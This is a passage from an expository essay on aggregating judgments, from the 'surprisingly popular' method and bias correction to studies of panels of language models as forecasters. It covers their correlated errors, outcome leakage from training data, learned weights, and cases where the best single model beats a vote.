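Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, tried the method on future events. They asked students about football games, online workers about the 2018 American elections, and mostly well-informed fans about basketball games. They also tested the participants' knowledge and treated the high scorers as experts. The table shows how often each method and the statistical forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight were right.

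| | Average individual | Majority | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football, all students | 52.8% | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| Football, tested experts | 54.9% | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| Elections, everyone | 60.8% | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| Elections, tested experts | 67.0% | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| Basketball, everyone | 61.8% | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

The surprisingly popular answer was less accurate than the majority for ordinary students predicting football. It was slightly more accurate for tested experts and for the basketball fans, but only by 2.5 to 6.5 correct predictions per study, which could easily be luck. Among people who merely rated themselves as extremely knowledgeable about politics, it was less accurate than the majority, at 71.8 percent against 77.3. Choosing FiveThirtyEight would have beaten every combination of these participants'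 opinions. These results make sense because nobody knows the winner of a future game in the way that some people know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania.

If people have no idea what others think and split their predictions evenly, the method returns the majority's answer, as the economist Aurelien Baillon notes in MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*. It can replace a correct majority answer with a wrong one when the majority underestimates the size of a mistaken minority. For example, if 20 percent of people believe a myth and expect 30 percent to agree with them, while everyone else expects only 10 percent to believe it, the average prediction is 14 percent. Actual belief is higher than that, so the myth is surprisingly popular and the method selects it. Someone who wants a particular answer to win can also lie by predicting few votes for it. Prelec and colleagues suggest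 discouraging this with payments that reward honest answers and accurate predictions.

### Correcting a known bias

If a bias is stable, the decision maker can correct for it. Huang and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to subtract each judge's average past error from that judge's new estimate. But a short record gives a poor estimate of the bias.

The panel of five judges described earlier had a shared bias of 4 and an expected squared error of 60, of which the bias caused 16. Subtracting the panel's average error on $n$ past questions from its new estimate removes the 16 but adds $44/n$, assuming the bias stays the same and the other errors are independent from one question to the next. With two past questions, the expected squared error is 66, which is worse than with no correction. With ten, it is 48.4. The smaller the bias is compared with the other errors, the more past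 questions are needed for the correction to help.

Some biases are so common that a decision maker can correct them without knowing the particular judges' track records. One is the tendency to underestimate large quantities. *Crowd control* cites an experiment in which people estimated the number of dots on sheets with between 36 and 1,010 dots and guessed too low every time, possibly because the mind compresses large quantities. Across 98 questions from an earlier study, the logarithm of the median estimate was about 0.9 times the logarithm of the true value, and the pattern held when the researchers asked 18 new questions. This implies a median estimate of about 500 when the true value is 1,000, and about 250,000 when it is a million.

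To reverse the bias, the decision maker divides the logarithm of the median by 0.9 and converts the result back. A median of 500 becomes about 1,000. But this works only for crowds that guess too low. Galton's visitors knew cattle, and their median of 1,208 pounds was almost right, but the correction would have raised it to about 2,660 pounds. The result also depends on the unit of measurement, which makes the correction unsafe for anything but counts. If the visitors had guessed in metric tons, it would have lowered their median to the equivalent of about 1,130 pounds.

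*Crowd control* used the pattern less directly, by changing which of other people's estimates participants saw. The researchers put 216 students into groups of 12 and asked 36 questions about large quantities. After giving a first estimate, each student saw between one and 11 estimates from the rest of the group and then answered again. Depending on the condition, the researchers picked these estimates at random, picked those closest to the group's median, or picked those closest to the median after correcting it for underestimation.

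Suppose the true value is 1,000, the group's median is 500, and a student says 400. If she sees estimates of 450, 500 and 600 and moves 30 percent of the way toward them on the logarithmic scale, her new estimate is 431. If she sees 700, 900 and 1,200 instead, it is 512. Both sets of estimates come from members of her own group, but the researchers picked the second set because its estimates are more likely to be right.

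Groups improved most when they saw estimates close to the corrected median. Seeing more than one estimate also reduced the bias. The researchers needed to know the usual size of the bias, but not the answer, and to control what people saw. They didn't tell the students how they had picked the estimates. If a group's first estimates are too high, as the Dutch casino visitors' were in 2015, the same procedure pushes its members further from the truth.

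## Tests with panels of language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are convenient judges. A researcher can put the same question to dozens of them in identical words, without showing any model another's answer. Doing the same with people requires volunteers, payments and separate cubicles. But developers train their models on much of the same text, so the models may make the same mistakes even when they answer separately.

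In the best-known early test, from 2024, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues took the median forecast of 12 models on 31 yes-or-no questions from a live forecasting tournament. The median was statistically indistinguishable from the forecast of a crowd of 925 people. The events had not yet happened, so no model could have learned the answers in training. But a test with 31 questions can detect only a large difference. Douven also points out that Schoenegger's team didn't test whether another way of combining the forecasts would have beaten the median or the best model.

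### One model asked many times

The simplest panel is one model that answers the same question repeatedly. Its answers differ because it picks its words partly at random. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested such panels on 529 Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate roughly. They collected about 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and measured errors in powers of ten. On that scale, an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low average out to the truth.

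Averaging 30 answers from the typical model reduced the error by only 1.7 percent compared with a single answer, and no model gained more than 5.4 percent. If the answers had scattered evenly around the truth on each question, averaging would have cut the error by 74 to 79 percent. Instead, each model had its own error on each question and repeated it nearly every time. These repeated errors made up 91 percent of the typical model's error variance, so 30 answers were worth about 1.1 independent ones. The casino players who guessed repeatedly gained little for the same reason.

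Making the models' answers more random changed the panels' error by at most about 1 percent. Discussion did no better. When copies of a model saw each other's answers and revised their own over three rounds, the spread of the answers fell by 93 percent but the repeated errors stayed the same, so the copies' convergence was no reason to trust their answer more. Copies that revised their answers alone improved at least as much.

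Answers from two different models had an error correlation of 0.59, so mixing models helped more. Panels of five similarly accurate models had errors 6.6 percent smaller than panels that each used only one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures significantly beat the best single-model panel. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this pattern accounted for only about a sixth of the variance of the repeated errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič used fairly small models with extended reasoning switched off, so the figures may not hold for larger models.

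### Different models, similar mistakes

On multiple-choice tests, language models often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer to questions that both got wrong. Two related models from Meta agreed on 97 percent of these questions. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99 percent, although neither company has announced any direct link between the models. More accurate models also tended to agree more when they were wrong, so a panel of the most accurate models may have highly correlated errors.

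Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared probability forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error correlation between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, while Spiro puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise."

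That conclusion goes too far. A forecast's error is the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 or 0, so two forecasts of the same event always share part of their error. Suppose two people know nothing about a set of events, half of which happen, and independently write down random probabilities around 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their errors will have a correlation of 0.86.

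Averaging these three models' forecasts would have helped. Their Brier scores were 0.161 for Claude, 0.182 for Gemini and 0.183 for GPT-4o. With the biases and correlations that Spiro reports, these scores imply about 0.150 for the average forecast, 7 percent better than Claude's score and 15 percent better than the models' average score. Because the three were nearly equally accurate, averaging could improve on them somewhat even though their errors were highly correlated. But all three overestimated the probability of the events, by 7 to 14 percentage points, and their average forecast would still have been about 11 points too high. The combined forecast of Metaculus's human users scored 0.084.

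If people consult the same few models before they forecast, their errors could become more correlated. Spiro looked for this in 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts shifted toward the models' forecasts, but they were also moving toward the truth. After allowing for that, Spiro found no significant influence from the models. The test had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, so it can't rule out such an influence.

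### Fifteen models and a prediction market

Douven asked 15 models for the probability of each of 254 events, using questions from Manifold Markets, a site where people bet play money on future events. Ten were commercial models from companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and five were small enough to run on a personal computer. All of them answered without searching the internet. Douven's main test uses the 94 questions that resolved after September 1, 2025, by which time every model's training data had ended.

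| Forecast on the 94 questions | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Median of the 15 models | 0.343 |
| Mean of the 15 models | 0.313 |
| Neural network trained on 160 earlier questions | 0.264 |
| Always saying 50% | 0.250 |
| Weighted combination learned from the same 160 questions | 0.241 |

The plain mean did much worse than always saying 50 percent, which would have beaten it by 0.063. The mean was on the right side of 50 percent for 51 percent of the questions, about as often as a coin toss would be. A logistic regression, which weights each model by how its past forecasts relate to the outcomes, beat the mean by 0.072, only slightly more than always saying 50 percent would have. The weighted forecast did contain some information, since it was on the right side for 57 percent of the questions.

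The weighted forecast was closer to the truth than the mean on only 46 of the 94 questions. Its advantage came from a few questions on which it did far better, probably because the mean was confidently wrong there. The neural network had a worse Brier score but beat the mean on 62 questions.

Douven also tested whether the weights simply favored the best models, which would have made learning the weights a hidden way of choosing. The size of a model's weight had a rank correlation of −0.08 with its accuracy and 0.48 with the independence of its errors from the other models' errors. With only 15 models, the second correlation falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a high probability from one of those nine models lowered the combined forecast. The best weights for human judges can also be negative when their errors are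 highly correlated.

A simple formula did almost as well as the learned weights. It subtracts the probability given by Claude Haiku from the one given by Gemini Pro and converts the difference into a probability. It scored 0.243 on the 94 questions, although Douven had found it with data that included 48 of them. The formula can't produce a probability below 27 percent or above 73 percent, so part of its success came from avoiding extreme forecasts.

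Human traders did much better than the models. On Douven's first 208 questions, the mean of the models scored 0.266. The market's final prices scored 0.098, and its prices in August 2025, when the newest models' training data ended, scored 0.132. The August comparison is imperfect because about three quarters of the questions had already resolved by then, so their market prices were closing prices and the models may have seen the outcomes in training. A better comparison uses the three GPT models, whose training data ended in September 2024, when only 27 of the questions had resolved. The market scored 0.204 at that date, and the GPT models scored between 0.328 and 0.347.

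Douven sees no conflict with the 2024 result. Schoenegger's human crowd consisted of tournament participants, while Manifold's traders bet repeatedly and react to news and to each other. A panel of models can match a tournament crowd and still be far less accurate than a crowd of traders.

### Models that already know the outcome

Researchers often test models on events that have already happened, because they can score the forecasts immediately. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish two problems with such tests. A model's training data may include the outcome, or the material supplied with the question may contain information from after the forecast date. In either case, the model may recall or read the answer instead of forecasting it.

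Knowing the outcomes of test questions can also make the wrong model look best. Suppose two models always say 50 percent when they have to forecast, but one remembers the outcomes of 40 percent of the test questions and answers those perfectly. Its Brier score is 0.15 and the other model's is 0.25. If a decision maker chooses the model with the better score, it will score 0.25 on new questions, the same as the model she rejected.

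Douven's data contain large differences of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was on the right side of 50 percent for 70 percent of the questions that resolved before its training data ended, and for 44 percent of the later ones. The mean of the five small models had a Brier score 36 percent higher than the mean of the ten commercial models on the 208 questions, but only 9 percent higher on the 94 clean questions. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth on the clean questions, and Llama 3.1 8B, one of the small models, rose from 14th to sixth. The 160 questions used to fit the weights of the learned combination all came from the period that some models might have remembered. Douven considers this a handicap, since the weights had to work on questions where memory was no help.

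The affected questions are hard to remove afterwards. Spiro dropped the 27 percent on which all three models were extremely confident and right, and GPT-4o's Brier score worsened from 0.183 to 0.242. But this rule also drops easy questions that the models could have answered without seeing the outcome. The human forecasters' score worsened too, from 0.084 to 0.100. Collecting forecasts before the events happen avoids the problem. Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM-SoccerArena*, with seven models and all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup. Access to web search improved the models' Brier scores by only 0.023.

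### Teams of weaker or fewer models

Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic asked which forecasts to combine when a forecaster can use only five. They used 113 questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament and five models, one of which they had trained for forecasting. They scored all 101 possible combinations of five forecasts with at most three from any one model. The best combination had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

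Aitchison and colleagues used a scale on which always saying 50 percent scores 0 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. When they left out Grok 4 and rebuilt the best team without it, the score fell by 1.7 points, although Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that each could replace the other. The researchers picked the best team with the same 113 questions that they used to score it, so a different team might do best on new questions. They regard the order of the models' contributions as more reliable than the exact sizes.

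Two weaker models combined can sometimes match or beat a stronger one. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied 70 models on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting questions. They formed 16 groups of models that had answered the same questions and compared the most accurate model in each group with pairs of less accurate ones. In 11 groups, at least one of these pairs, combined with learned weights, matched or beat the most accurate model.

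Peng and colleagues tested about 70 pairs per group, so luck partly explains the best pair's result. With learned weights, 28 percent of all 1,121 pairs matched or beat the strongest model, but only 6 percent did with a plain average. The learned weights need not add up to 100 percent, so they can also correct forecasts that are consistently too high, but Peng and colleagues found that correcting the models individually does not generally explain the gains. They learned the weights from a random half of the questions, some of which resolved after the questions in the test half, and a forecaster could not have done that in real time. Adding a third model raised the number of groups with a successful team from 11 to 12, and larger teams did no better.

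Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse by Reasoning*, tried to replace a panel of 25 models with a panel of three. They gave all the models 350 problems in subjects such as mathematics, planning and programming, and used software to measure how similar their written reasoning was. They then sorted the models into three groups and took the most typical model from each. Unlike a select crowd, these models were chosen without regard to past accuracy. They tested the panels on two sets of 100 forecasting questions, all of which resolved after the models' training data ended.

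| Panel | Score on FutureX-Past | Share right on Bench to the Future |
|---|---|---|
| All 25 models | 0.296 | 80% |
| The most typical model from each group | 0.302 | 81% |
| A random model from each group, on average | 0.274 | 77% |
| The most dissimilar models within each group, 12 in all | 0.272 | 78% |
| One model chosen for its accuracy on other questions | 0.265 | 79% |

The three typical models did about as well as all 25 for roughly a fifth of the cost. They differed by only one question on Bench to the Future, so they were not clearly better. About one in eight random trios did as well. When Chetlapalli and colleagues grouped the models by a different method, the three typical models scored 0.270 on FutureX-Past and 83 percent on Bench to the Future. Choosing the most dissimilar models was worse than using everyone, because a model can be unusual simply by being wrong often, which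 adds diversity without improving the vote.

### Where the best model beat the combinations

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, report the clearest result against combining. They chose 30 technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and asked models which project in each pair would raise more. Each model's 870 comparisons gave a full ranking of the projects. They recorded all the predictions before the fundraising ended, so no model could have known the results.

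In a test by Csaszar and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking correlated at 0.74 with the final ranking by money raised, while the 20 models averaged about 0.51. Three investors with MBA training scored between 0.04 and 0.45, and the combined judgments of 346 managers scored 0.19. The researchers also combined the top three models, all 20 models, the humans, and the models and humans together, but none of these combinations matched Gemini 2.5 Pro. Combining it with the best investor lowered its score to 0.67. Combining it with GPT-5 Mini, which had scored 0.71 on its own, raised the score to 0.77, but the difference was not statistically significant.

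Majority votes have been less accurate than the best model in other fields too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, and the best model on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, so other models could have corrected the best one on at most 7.9 percent of them. The vote corrected some of those errors, but it also overruled the best model on questions that model had answered correctly, and the net loss was 6.2 percentage points. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, so a mistake could easily win the vote.

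*Wavering Oracles* (2026) found a similar gap on questions with known answers. The most popular answer among seven models was right 88.6 percent of the time, while the best model was right 95.3 percent. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.285, which makes seven models equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Pairs of models gave the same answer 70.5 percent of the time on average. Two models that are each right on 95 percent of questions must agree on at least 90 percent, so some of the seven must have been much less accurate than the best.

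### Why the results differ

Whether a combination beats the best model depends on how much better that model is and how often the others repeat its errors. In *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, Ali (2026) analyzed 767,520 answers from ten open-weight models to science and cybersecurity problems, separating the errors that combining models fixes from the correct answers it spoils. Three measures predict the gain from combining two models: the gap in their accuracy, the accuracy they could reach together, and the correlation of their errors after adjusting for accuracy. The unadjusted correlation explained at most 9 percent of the differences in gain between pairs, while the adjusted correlation explained 67 percent on one of the science tests.

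The adjustment matters because a large gap in accuracy makes the correlation look low. Suppose one model is right 95 percent of the time and another 60 percent, and the weaker model misses every question the stronger one misses. Their errors then have a correlation of only 0.28, but the weaker model can never correct the stronger one. The low average correlation in *Wavering Oracles* therefore doesn't show that the models complemented each other well.

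For probability forecasts, the earlier formula for two unbiased judges gives how much worse one judge can be before averaging stops helping. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the plain average beats the stronger judge as long as the weaker judge's mean squared error is less than about 2.1 times the stronger's. At 0.77, the average correlation in Spiro's test, the weaker judge's error can be only 27 percent larger. Spiro's models were within 14 percent of each other, so averaging them would have helped. Aitchison and colleagues' models also had similar scores. The Kickstarter models differed much more, and the tests on Colombian law and in *Wavering Oracles* had a clear leader. Learned weights can still help when the gap is too large for a plain average, which is why Peng and colleagues' weaker pairs succeeded more than four times as often with them.

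The PAR model adds the condition that someone must be able to identify the better judge, but most of these tests identified the best model only after scoring it. Csaszar and colleagues repeated their tournament with 26 other projects, and the models' rankings in the two tournaments had a correlation of about 0.54. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the larger GPT-5 models were again among the strongest. A firm could therefore have used the first tournament to pick a good model, but not to be sure of picking the best. The results for combining models also benefited from hindsight, since Aitchison's best team and Peng's successful pairs were the winners among many candidates.

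To compare choosing with voting, Chetlapalli and colleagues picked the model that had been most accurate on 80 questions, tested it on the other 20, and repeated this until they had covered all 100. On Bench to the Future, the chosen model was right on 79 percent of the questions and the vote of all 25 models on 80 percent. The model that proved most accurate over all 100 was right on 82 percent. On FutureX-Past, the chosen model scored 0.265 and the vote scored 0.296. Choosing a model by its record on 80 questions did not beat voting in either test, but a difference of one question in 100 on Bench to the Future is no evidence that voting was better there. The vote on that benchmark also cost about 16 times as much as the chosen model.
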